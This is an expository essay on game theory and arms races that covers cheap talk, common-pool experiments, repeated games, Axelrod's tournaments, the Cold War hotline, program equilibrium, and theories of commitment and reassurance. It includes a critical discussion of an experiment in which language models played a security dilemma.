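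Aumann's objection does not apply to payoffs of this kind. Clark, Kay and Sefton ran experiments with both these payoffs and Aumann's. Talk moved play towards the better outcome, but with Aumann's type of payoffs it was less effective and agreements to cooperate proved fragile, which supports his objection.

Charness also used payoffs of Aumann's type, but varied whether players sent their message before or after choosing a move. Talk was highly effective when the message came first, even though the sender had a motive to lie, and much less effective when it came second. Farrell had suspected that the order would matter in this way.

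These experiments suggest that Aumann identified a real weakness in promises between players, but overstated it for people who have not yet decided what to do. Governments are often in a worse position because they have already decided by the time they talk. A weapons programme, for example, may have had a budget and staff for years before a minister offers any reassurance about it.

### Talk and the power to punish

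The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied talk in a different dilemma, the overuse of a common-pool resource. Such a resource, like a fishing ground, is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is lost to the others. In the laboratory version, each participant divides tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return falls as the group puts more into it.

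Participants who cannot communicate invest far too much in the shared resource. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports that those with 10 tokens each earned on average 37 per cent of the maximum available from it. Those with 25 tokens, who had more capacity to overuse the resource, earned −3 per cent, so they would have done slightly better to leave it alone.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested talking and fines, separately and together. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could not talk but could pay to fine one another. A third set of groups talked once and could then impose fines in later rounds.

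Ostrom recalls in *Beyond Markets and States* that allowing people to talk, even without fines, reduced overharvesting and raised joint earnings, contrary to the theory's predictions. Fines without talk were much less useful because imposing and paying them used up much of what the group gained. The most successful groups talked, agreed on a plan and chose their own system of fines, which they then seldom needed.

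Later experiments with shared resources have also found talk more useful than fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes an experiment by researchers at Arizona State and Indiana universities, including Ostrom, in which participants steered figures around a screen to collect tokens. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that punishment by other players did not increase cooperation or the yield from a common resource, whether or not the players could make informal agreements. The agreements were non-binding but significantly more effective than punishment.

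This seems to conflict with the average effect of punishment that Jin and colleagues report, 0.60, which is larger than their figure for talk. Differences between the games may explain this. According to Cason and Gangadharan, earlier successes with punishment came from games with linear payoffs, in which each extra contribution has the same cost and the same benefit. In a common-pool game, the right amount to take depends on what everyone else takes, so players who have never discussed it may disagree about who deserves a fine.

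It also matters whether groups can talk or punish first. In *Covenants before the swords*, the members of each group differed from one another, which made it harder to settle what each should contribute. Talking allowed most groups to reach an agreement, and the threat of punishment discouraged members from breaking it. Groups that talked first used far fewer sanctions. When groups could punish first, their history of sanctioning made them less likely to reach an agreement once they could talk. Most agreements aimed at equality, which left earnings well below the maximum.

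Rival states can punish each other to some extent, for instance through tariffs or export controls, so the arrangement with both talk and sanctions is probably closest to their situation. The experiments give them a reason to agree on what counts as a breach before punishing one.

### From individuals to governments

Most participants in these experiments decide individually, whereas governments decide collectively. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut and colleagues (2003) combined 130 comparisons of individuals and groups in games that mix common and opposing interests, and found that groups were generally more competitive. They attribute this to greater fear and greed, since members of a group tend to expect hostility from the other side and can encourage one another to pursue their own side's advantage.

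The gap between groups and individuals was also larger when the two sides could communicate freely, probably because talking helps two individuals more than it helps two groups. If so, the averages in the meta-analyses overstate how much talking would help two cabinets. The same study found that the gap was widest when the conflict of interest was severe, which is another reason for caution.

Officials also answer to other people. If talk works because people dislike breaking their own promises, it should work best when the person who makes the promise also decides whether to keep it. A negotiator may feel bound by an assurance, but a defence minister who did not give it, or a later government that never heard it, may not. The minister may even feel a duty to break the promise if that makes the country safer. However, a leader who breaks a public promise may be embarrassed in a way that an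 anonymous student in an experiment would not be.

Jin and colleagues found no difference in cooperation between student and non-student samples, which weakens the common complaint that the results apply only to undergraduates. But experiments like these seldom recruit senior officials, and even non-students in a laboratory don't have to run a ministry or answer to voters.

The difference in stakes is harder to dismiss. Jin and colleagues find that playing for real rewards instead of hypothetical ones raises cooperation by only 0.15, and even that small effect is uncertain. But participants can afford to lose these rewards, whereas a state that refrains while its rival arms could lose a war. In the earlier stag hunt, A needed to be more than 50 per cent sure that B would refrain. If the payoff for being caught unarmed fell from 0 to −8, A would need to be more than 90 per cent sure. A message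 that raised A's confidence from 40 to 60 per cent would change its choice in the first game but not in the second.

Balliet found that communication had a stronger effect in larger groups than in smaller ones, so the weaker effect is the relevant one for two rival states.

### Language models in a security dilemma

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as participants. In each period, two agents simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing. Their instructions ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, and any attack ended the game.

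In the baseline version, the game stopped after ten periods, but the agents did not know this in advance. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, letting the agents send non-binding public messages, adding a third agent, or telling the two agents that there would be exactly ten periods. Each of four models played 20 games of each version, for a total of 320. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the totals and differences that Chupilkin reports.

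| Model | Baseline | With messages | Three agents | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 30 | 95 | 100 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| All four | 65 | 42.5 | 81.3 | 100 |

Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces conflict by letting agents signal their intentions and reciprocate. Some of the messages fit this explanation. For example, one GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise.

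The timing of the wars makes this explanation doubtful. Agents could read a rival's message only in the next period, and 33 of the 34 wars in the games with messages began in the first period, before any agent had a message to read. In the baseline games, which had no messages, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period. Of the games with no war in the first period, one of the 47 with messages and one of the 29 without later ended in war. These are too few wars to show any effect of the messages themselves.

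Nearly all the difference had therefore appeared before either agent had heard from the other. The agents may have been more peaceful because they expected a conversation, because writing a friendly message made them more likely to act on it, or simply because the instructions mentioned a message channel. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, none of which involves the exchange of information that diplomats hope for.

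The results of the games with a known end fit a textbook argument. Both agents should attack in the tenth and last period, because there is no future cooperation to protect. That leaves nothing to protect in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Some agents wrote out this reasoning before choosing, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period.

Human players follow the argument less reliably than the models do. Jin and colleagues found no clear relation between cooperation and whether people knew when a game would end. Their comparison is rough, because they counted games played only once as having a known end, but they found nothing like the models' jump to war in every game.

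Chupilkin warns against treating the results as direct evidence about states, because the agents' behaviour reflects their training and instructions. The game also leaves out private information, allies and domestic politics. The table shows that messages lowered the overall rate of war by 22.5 percentage points, whereas replacing GPT-5 with Sonnet in the baseline lowered it by 95. Anyone using such a game to predict two governments' behaviour would therefore first have to decide which model resembled them, and the experiment provides no way to do that.

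## Repeated dealings, accidents and crisis hotlines

Rival governments decide whether to arm in each year's budget, and each has some idea of what the other did the year before. If B arms this year, A can respond next year, and the prospect of that response may restrain B even if the two governments never communicate.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose each state refrains from arming until its rival arms, and from then on arms in every round. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. The threat is believable because arming is the best reply to a rival that arms, but whether it deters a state depends on how much that state cares about later rounds. Let δ (delta) be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the current one. A low δ may mean the government is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. A payoff of 3 is worth 3δ today if it comes in the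 next round, 3δ² if it comes a round later, and so on.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state that keeps refraining against such a rival gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that arms gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 3 and 5 − 4δ, so refraining is at least as good when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. This assumes that the rival notices the cheating within one round. Slower detection raises the minimum δ.

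If the payoff for arming alone rises from 5 to 50, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to (50 − 3)/(50 − 1), or about 0.96, because the cheat gains an extra 47 at once and then loses only 2 a round to retaliation. For a perfectly patient government, δ is the probability that the rivalry continues for another round, so the minimum expected length of the rivalry rises from two rounds to almost 25. Reciprocity is therefore weak in a winner-takes-all contest. It fails altogether if the loser can no longer retaliate and the winner goes on collecting 5 in every later round, because then no δ below 1 is high enough.

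A known last round also removes the threat, by the same backward reasoning that some of Chupilkin's language models wrote out before attacking. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) note in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* that cooperation between people also eventually breaks down in experiments with a fixed number of rounds if the players cannot communicate. Governments rarely know when their dealings will end, but a belief that one side will soon have a decisive lead could have much the same effect.

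Even when δ is high enough, restraint is only one possible outcome. As Arechar and colleagues point out, repeating a game never eliminates the equilibria it had when played once, so two states that always arm are still in equilibrium. Many pairs of more complicated rules are also equilibria, including some under which one side does better than the other. The table below shows the total payoffs when δ is 0.6 and each state either follows grim trigger or always arms.

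| | B follows grim trigger | B always arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows grim trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **A always arms** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

This is a stag hunt. A should follow grim trigger only if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If δ rises to 0.8, the required probability falls to one in seven. With repetition, a message that raises A's confidence in B can therefore change what A does, which it could not do in a single prisoner's dilemma.

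### Axelrod's tournaments and the trenches

Around 1980 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Fourteen people entered the first tournament, and Axelrod added a program that chose at random. Each game lasted 200 rounds, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used here. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move.

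Tit-for-tat averaged about 504 points a game, compared with the 600 that two constant cooperators would each get. It can at best tie its opponent in a game, because it never defects first. It won the tournament by scoring fairly well against nearly every program. None of the top eight programs ever defected first. Axelrod published these results before holding a second tournament, in which he made the length of the games uncertain. He received 62 entries, many of them attempts to improve on tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat won again.

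Tit-for-tat's result depends on the other programs in the field. If all of them always defected, it would come last, because it would cooperate in the first round of every game and be exploited. Axelrod stressed that no rule is best against all opponents. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that a player can protect itself against exploitation and still give others a reason to cooperate, without exchanging messages.

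He found a similar pattern among soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War, drawing on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of their diaries and letters. The same small units often faced each other for weeks. Soldiers on both sides learned to hold their fire at mealtimes or while the other side was bringing up rations, and to shell the same spot at the same hour so that the other side could avoid it. They called this "live and let live". Some early truces began with shouted agreements, which officers could detect and punish, but later ones were unspoken. Snipers would fire at one point on a wall until they cut a hole in it, to show what they could do if they chose. When one side broke the pattern, the other often fired back two or three shots for each one it received.

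When a battalion left the line, its men explained the local truce to their replacements, so it could outlast the people who had started it. The high commands wanted their troops to fight, but they could not easily tell a soldier who missed deliberately from one who shot badly. The truces ended when headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches. Units could not fake a raid, because it produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. The raids also provoked retaliation that neither side could predict or contain.

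The truces are good evidence that enemies can cooperate by watching each other's conduct, but they were kept by small groups of men who wanted to stay alive, while their governments were trying to win. It is also doubtful that these men were in a prisoner's dilemma. A rifleman who shot at an opponent on a quiet morning gained little and drew fire on himself, so in some sectors holding fire may have been the better choice even if the two sides had faced each other for only a day.

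### What a repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state that refrains from arming while its rival arms gets 0 for that round and starts the next round as strong as before. Real weapons last beyond the year in which a state builds them, and the state can use them. Fearon (2011) argues in *Arming and Arms Races* that these two facts count against using any standard repeated game to model arms races.

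In each period of Fearon's model, two states decide whether to add one unit of weapons, see what the other built, and then decide whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many weapons as the defender, and the loser is eliminated. If the states are patient and value conquest enough, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none, and then they stop. If *m* is 1.5, they stop at three units each, because four against three is not enough to win. If *m* is 1.1, they stop at eleven each. When building to a stable level would cost too much, they fight at the start.

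Peace in this model comes from having enough weapons, and neither state has to refrain in the hope that the other will too. Falling behind is also more dangerous than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With *m* at 1.5, a state with four units can lose everything if a rival with five builds once more and it does not, and an eliminated state cannot retaliate. Fearon assumes that each state knows the other's aims and can count its weapons, so his model leaves out most of the suspicion discussed earlier. It does show that the patience condition of 0.5 is of little use for analyzing a race that one round of cheating could decide.

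In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) keep the repeated game as a model of arms races, despite the objection that real states can respond to each other's moves. They say that if a state can respond within a week, the race can be treated as a game played every week. They focus on how unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation fare when intelligence is imperfect, governments misrepresent themselves, and states have problems of interpretation and control. Under those conditions, a state may retaliate for something its rival never did or its rival's leaders never ordered.

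### One misread move

Two states that play tit-for-tat can keep the peace indefinitely if they never make a mistake. Suppose that in the first round below, B's intelligence service wrongly reports that A has armed.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refrains | Refrains | B misreads A's restraint as arming |
| 2 | Refrains | Arms | B retaliates for round 1 |
| 3 | Arms | Refrains | A retaliates for round 2 |
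| 4 | Refrains | Arms | B retaliates for round 3 |

The feud then continues indefinitely, with each state convinced that it is only responding. Their payoffs alternate between 5 and 0, so each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second mistake may end the feud or lead both states to arm in the same round. If arming and restraint are equally easy to misread, all four combinations of choices occur equally often in the long run, and the average falls to 2.25, the same as if both states chose by coin toss. The result is worse if a wary intelligence service sometimes mistakes restraint for arming but never the reverse, because both states eventually arm and then keep arming indefinitely.

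Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misread each move, and tit-for-tat still came first, even though misreadings set off long feuds. But most of its opponents were also vulnerable to errors. Grim trigger is even more fragile, because a single misreading ends cooperation for good.

One remedy is to let some offences pass. Suppose each state retaliates only three times out of four. After one misread move, the feud lasts an average of three retaliations before one side forgives. More forgiveness would end it sooner, but too much would give the rival a reason to cheat. If A forgives with probability *q*, a patient B that arms in one round and refrains in the next gets 5 and then an average of 3*q*, compared with 6 from two rounds of mutual restraint. B therefore gains by cheating once *q* exceeds one third. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after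 two defections in a row, ignores an isolated mistake, but a rival can arm every other round against it and average 4. Axelrod calculated that this rule would have won his first tournament. When someone entered it in the second, more exploitative programs took advantage of it and it finished 24th.

A state can also accept punishment for its own mistake. If A arms by accident, knows it, and doesn't arm again after B retaliates, the feud stops after one exchange. This doesn't help in the example above, where A did nothing wrong and doesn't know why B is punishing it.

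An explanation can help in that case. If A learns why B armed, tells B that the report was false and is believed, both can return to restraint in the next round without having to forgive any real offence. Axelrod recounts an incident in which a shell landed near British soldiers during a quiet spell, and both sides took cover. A German then climbed up and called across that his side was very sorry, hoped no one was hurt, and blamed the Prussian artillery. The British could not have learned from the shell alone that the soldiers opposite regretted the shelling.

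### Experiments with accidents and messages

Arechar and colleagues tested such explanations on 312 people in Nottingham. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with probability 7/8. In every round, the computer also had a 1/8 chance of reversing a player's choice, and the partner saw only the result. Some players had to attach one of two messages, in effect "I chose to cooperate" or "I chose to defect". They could lie, and nobody could check the message.

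A player who cooperated gave up an amount, and the partner received either 2 or 1.5 times that amount. With the higher return, messages raised cooperation in the first round from 47 to 60 per cent. With the lower return, they seem to have reduced it from 39 to 28 per cent, though that difference was only marginally significant. Only the higher return was large enough for grim trigger to be an equilibrium despite the errors, so cheap talk helped only where the players already had a selfish reason to cooperate.

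Most messages were true, but most excuses were false. When a partner's move registered as defection and the partner claimed to have chosen cooperation, the claim was true 24 per cent of the time in the version with the higher return and 8 per cent in the version with the lower return. In the lower-return version, players who usually opened a game by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned more than everyone else.

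Players took the partner's record into account. With the higher return, they forgave 52 per cent of defections that came with an excuse if the partner had cooperated, and said so, in the previous round. They forgave 16 per cent if the partner had also defected and given the same excuse in that round. After a cooperative round, admitting a defection worked less well than giving an excuse, because players forgave only 29 per cent of admitted defections.

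Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, varied how much 458 people in Konstanz could talk to their partners. Some pairs could not communicate, some could chat for two minutes before the first round, and some could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round. The experiment also varied what players could see of each other's choices. In the clearest condition, they saw the actual choices. In the least clear, each player received a report of the partner's choice that was wrong one time in ten, and did not know what report the partner had received. Governments are often in this position, since they cannot be sure how their actions look to the other government.

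These errors make simple threats less useful. With the payoffs that Dvorak and Fehrler used, grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.5 when players can see each other's choices, and at least 0.65 when both see the same reports and each report is wrong one time in ten. Even when δ is high enough, at least one of the two reports is wrong in 19 per cent of rounds, so cooperation between two grim players would last only about five rounds on average.

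A single conversation at the start greatly increased cooperation in every condition, and most of the gain lasted when players could see each other's choices. In the condition where players had the least clear information about each other's choices, cooperation fell by 35 percentage points over eleven rounds if they had talked only at the start, and by less than one point if they could talk before every round. Regular talk also helped players return to cooperation after both sides appeared to have defected. By the last three games in that condition, players who had just defected and received a report that their partner had too went back to cooperating 37 per cent of the time if they could talk before every round, compared with 7 per cent if they had talked only at the start. Many players used the chat to tell each other truthfully what reports they had received.

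Dvorak and Fehrler found that cooperation was highest with regular talk in all their conditions, although theory had given some reason to fear the opposite. Permanent retaliation hurts both sides, so two players who can talk after a breach may agree to forget it and start afresh. If each expects this, the threat of retaliation no longer deters either of them. The experimental results favour a standing channel over a single summit, particularly for rivals that cannot easily observe each other's actions, although students with a few euros at stake may find it easier to start afresh than governments do.

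### The Moscow–Washington hotline

In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, President John Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to negotiate through ordinary diplomatic channels. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) cites an account in which messages sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess Moscow's intentions.

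The idea of a direct link dated from at least 1958, but only the crisis made both governments want one. On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed it in a paper on the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August. According to Miller, the memorandum was their first bilateral arms control agreement. It limited no weapons and did not require either side to trust the other's promises, which may explain why they agreed on it so quickly when their other arms talks had failed.

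The hotline was a teletype circuit that ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. The famous red telephone never existed, as Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) explains. The two governments later added satellite links, fax machines and, in 2008, email.

Nearly four years passed before either leader sent a message of substance. War broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours on 5 June 1967, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that morning. The two leaders had exchanged 20 messages by the end of the war on 10 June, according to the State Department's *217. Editorial Note*. American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts how to address Kosygin, so Johnson's first message opened with "Comrade Kosygin", which made the Soviets wonder whether he was mocking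 them.

On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet observers might have taken the aircraft for an American intervention in the war. Declassified documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* record what followed. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate. His message left Washington at 11.17 a.m. and reached Moscow seven minutes later. Kosygin replied within about an hour that he had passed it to the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, later called this a very successful use of the line and said it had greatly impressed the Russians.

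The explanation was not quite accurate. The American fleet commander had authorised the pilots to destroy attackers if necessary to protect the ship, and he had ordered the aircraft back more than half an hour before Johnson's message went out. The White House apparently did not know about the navy's latest orders. A hotline between two leaders does not speed up communication within their governments. Kosygin had a similar problem two days earlier, when he took more than eight hours to answer an American proposal for a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal. In the meantime, his ambassador at the United Nations agreed to a ceasefire without the withdrawal that Kosygin wanted.

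Leaders have also used the hotline to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, then President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a message meant, in his words, "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter said that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency. Miller adds that speed can do harm if a crisis calls for delay, or for ambiguity that lets one side back down without humiliation.

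### Why a rival would believe the explanation

A government preparing a surprise attack will call its actions an accident, just as a government that has made a mistake will. The claim alone therefore does not show which is true, and sending it over a hotline does not make it harder to fake. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, has warned that hotlines can be used for propaganda and deception.

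One reason for the two governments to be honest is that they will need the line again. Suppose a trusted line is worth 1 to a government in every future round, and a discovered lie would destroy that trust permanently. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the future value of the line is 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 9. The government would not lie about a stray aircraft to gain 2 or 3, but it would lie to gain 20 from a successful surprise attack. Its explanations are therefore less believable when the stakes are higher, which is when its rival most needs to know the truth.

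This argument favours using a line often. The original hotline was for emergencies only, so each side had few chances to test the other's honesty. American and Russian officers managing air operations over Syria reportedly used a hotline up to ten or twelve times a day. An officer who said an aircraft would stay in one area could be proved wrong within minutes, and each accurate report gave the other side a little more reason to believe the next.

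An explanation is also more credible if the listener can check it soon. If the aircraft Johnson sent to the Liberty had gone on to bomb Egypt, the Soviets would have seen the attack and known his account was false, so lying would have gained him very little. His messages on 10 June were harder to confirm. Israel was advancing in Syria, and Kosygin warned that if it did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones. Johnson replied calmly, passing on an Israeli report that the firing had stopped. Kosygin, who was in constant contact with Damascus, answered that this was "not borne out". The Americans also had doubts, and a senior State Department official warned the Israeli ambassador that American credibility with the Russians would suffer if the report was wrong.

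Meanwhile Johnson sent Moscow a signal without words by having the Sixth Fleet turn towards the eastern Mediterranean. The director of the CIA had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course immediately. The tension eased when televised UN Security Council proceedings showed that Israel had accepted the UN's ceasefire arrangements, and it became clear that the fighting in Syria was ending.

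## Making a promise credible to a rival

Kosygin could find out within hours whether Johnson had told the truth about the aircraft, but a rival cannot yet check a promise not to build a weapon next year. It has to judge whether the other government will still want to keep the promise when the time comes. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, that government will break its promise unless something has changed its payoffs or removed its option to do so.

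### Forfeits

Suppose each state loses something of value *F* if it arms. Arming is then worth 5 − *F* if the rival refrains and 1 − *F* if the rival also arms, while refraining is still worth 3 and 0 in those two cases. Refraining is better against a restrained rival if *F* is more than 2, and against an armed rival if *F* is more than 1. If *F* is more than 2, refraining is therefore the dominant strategy for both states, so neither arms and neither loses *F*.

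A smaller forfeit may only turn the situation into a game of chicken, in which each state would still arm if it expected the other to hold back. With a forfeit of 1.5, for example, arming alone yields 3.5 and mutual arming yields −0.5. The forfeit also has to increase with the payoff from arming alone. If arming alone yielded 50 before the forfeit, the forfeit would have to exceed 47.

The effect of a forfeit also depends on when it falls due. If it falls due only when a state arms against a restrained rival, the payoff for mutual arming stays at 1. With *F* at 3, this gives the stag hunt table, in which two frightened states may still both arm. A forfeit that falls due whenever a state arms removes that outcome, but it also punishes arming in self-defence. A government is unlikely to accept such a forfeit unless it is sure that its rival's is real.

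Forfeits normally require talks, because the two sides have to agree on what each will stake and who will judge whether either has armed. If only A accepts a forfeit, B can arm and get a payoff of 5.

### Binding only one side

A state can also bind itself without asking its rival. The result depends on whether it attaches a condition.

| What A will do | B gets by refraining | B gets by arming | B's best reply |
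|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, having made no commitment | 0 | 1 | Arm |
| Refrain whatever B does | 3 | 5 | Arm |
| Refrain if B refrains, arm if B arms | 3 | 1 | Refrain |

The unconditional commitment leaves A with 0, less than the 1 it would get from mutual arming. The conditional commitment gives both states 3, even though B has promised nothing.

B has to know A's rule and believe that A cannot depart from it. The threat in the rule is easy to believe, since arming is A's best reply to an armed rival. The promise is harder to believe, because once B has refrained, A could get 5 by arming. A therefore needs to bind itself only to the promise. A also has to learn what B has done before acting.

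A conditional commitment therefore needs no negotiation, but each side must be able to observe the other. Such commitments can still fail to prevent arming if both governments adopt the rule of copying each other, because they would be following it whether both refrained or both armed.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) offers a way out of this circle. In its version of the game, each player writes a computer program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's text. In Tennenholtz's solution, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

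If both players submit this program, the texts match and both programs cooperate. If B submits anything else, even a program that always cooperates, A's program defects and B gets at most 1 instead of 3. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Because the program only compares two texts, it avoids the circular problem of each side having to predict the other.

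Tennenholtz also proved that any payoffs the players could reach in the original game can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could secure against a rival trying to hurt it. In the arming table that minimum is 1. Two matching programs could have A always refrain while B arms half the time, which would give A an average of 1.5 and B an average of 4. The players still have to agree on which program to write, and Tennenholtz assumes that they already share a programming language, so this device needs more prior contact than a conditional commitment by one side.

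These equilibria are also "very brittle", as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer put it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their texts differ by a single character. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a more robust program. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other for ever. If it is 5 per cent, a rival that always defects gets an average payoff of 1.2, still far below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

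Cooper and colleagues suggest that such games can represent institutions that are transparent to each other. For example, two legislatures might each ban a weapon for as long as the other country has the same ban in force. But a legislature can repeal its law and an army can ignore it, whereas players can't change a submitted program during the game. Reading a rival's rules therefore helps only if those rules control what the rival does.

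### Two obstacles to a bargain

Disputes between states often concern something they could divide. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) made the question of why rational governments would ever fight over such things central to the study of war. Suppose A and B both claim territory worth 100. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would do better with any division that gave A between 50 and 70.

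Fearon gives two main explanations for why governments fail to reach a bargain. They may have private information and reasons to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to the bargain.

States are tempted to lie about their resolve because looking more determined gets them better terms. Suppose B announces which interests it would fight for, and A grabs less when B sounds tougher. B will then make whatever announcement leads to the smallest grab, whether or not it would fight, so A has no reason to listen, which is Aumann's objection applied to threats. In Fearon's model, announcements that carry no penalty for bluffing do not change the risk of war.

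The crisis of July 1914 followed this pattern. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders had expected such language whatever Russia intended. Three days earlier, their secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how strongly he supported Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Hiding this kept him from asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time backing down had become harder for everyone.

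A state can sometimes harm itself by telling a rival the truth. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have offered more in the negotiations of 1903. But they had no reason to take Japan's word for the quality of its troops, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have failed.

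A signal is more convincing if a less determined state would not want to send it. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances among the usual ways to send such a signal. But the acts that best show a state's willingness to fight often make fighting more likely.

### When power shifts

The second obstacle remains even if each side knows everything about the other. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a large and rapid shift in power can make even a sincere promise worthless.

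Suppose states A and B share benefits worth 100 a year, and each values a benefit received next year at 0.9 of the same benefit this year, so the whole stream is worth 1,000 today. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the benefits and give the rest to the winner. A would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war fought this year and a 70 per cent chance of winning one fought in any later year.

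If B attacks now, it can expect 70 per cent of 80 a year, worth 560 in total. If it waits, it can get at most the full 100 this year. From next year A could get an average of 56 a year by fighting, so A will accept no less, leaving B with at most 44. Waiting is therefore worth at most 496 to B, so it attacks.

A permanent division of 60 for B and 40 for A would have left both better off than a war now. B would have got 600 instead of the 560 it expects from war, and A 400 instead of 240. A would willingly promise this division today, but next year it will be able to insist on 56 for itself. B attacks because it fears having to accept that worse settlement, and frank talks would only confirm that it has reason to.

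The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 30 to 70 per cent in equal steps over four years, B could keep everything for four years and 44 a year afterwards. That is worth about 633, so B would not attack.

Powell uses the 1930s to show that more information can bring war closer. Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, but as it learned more, it became surer that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. Powell also thinks that disputes over things that can't be divided are commitment problems. Two states that both want a holy city could draw lots for it, with each state's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser could still refuse to hand the city over.

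One remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising state to limit its own new strength or transfer some of it to its rival. In the example, if A held its chance of winning at 60 per cent, waiting would be worth 568 to B and there would be no war. A would end up with 432 instead of 240. A could limit itself without B's agreement, but B would have to see that the limit was real and would last.

### Kydd's theory of reassurance

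Some governments already intend to keep their word and only need to prove it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that they can do so through costly signals, provided that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. The signal must be a concession large enough that an aggressor would not make it, yet safe enough for a trustworthy state to make.

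Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* why such concessions should exist. Any state that cooperates with a defector suffers the same loss, but only a hostile state gives up a gain by not exploiting a cooperative rival. In their version of Kydd's game, a benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative rival, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Either type gets 0 from mutual defection and loses 1 if it cooperates alone. A benign state therefore has stag hunt preferences, and a hostile state has prisoner's dilemma preferences.

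The states play twice, with lower stakes in the first round. Suppose each thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the other is benign. A benign state would need to be at least 50 per cent sure of this to cooperate in the second round, so without further evidence it would not cooperate. The table gives each type's expected total payoff if rivals take a first-round concession as proof of good intentions.

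| First-round stakes, as a share of the second | Benign state concedes | Benign state holds back | Hostile state concedes | Hostile state holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.32 |

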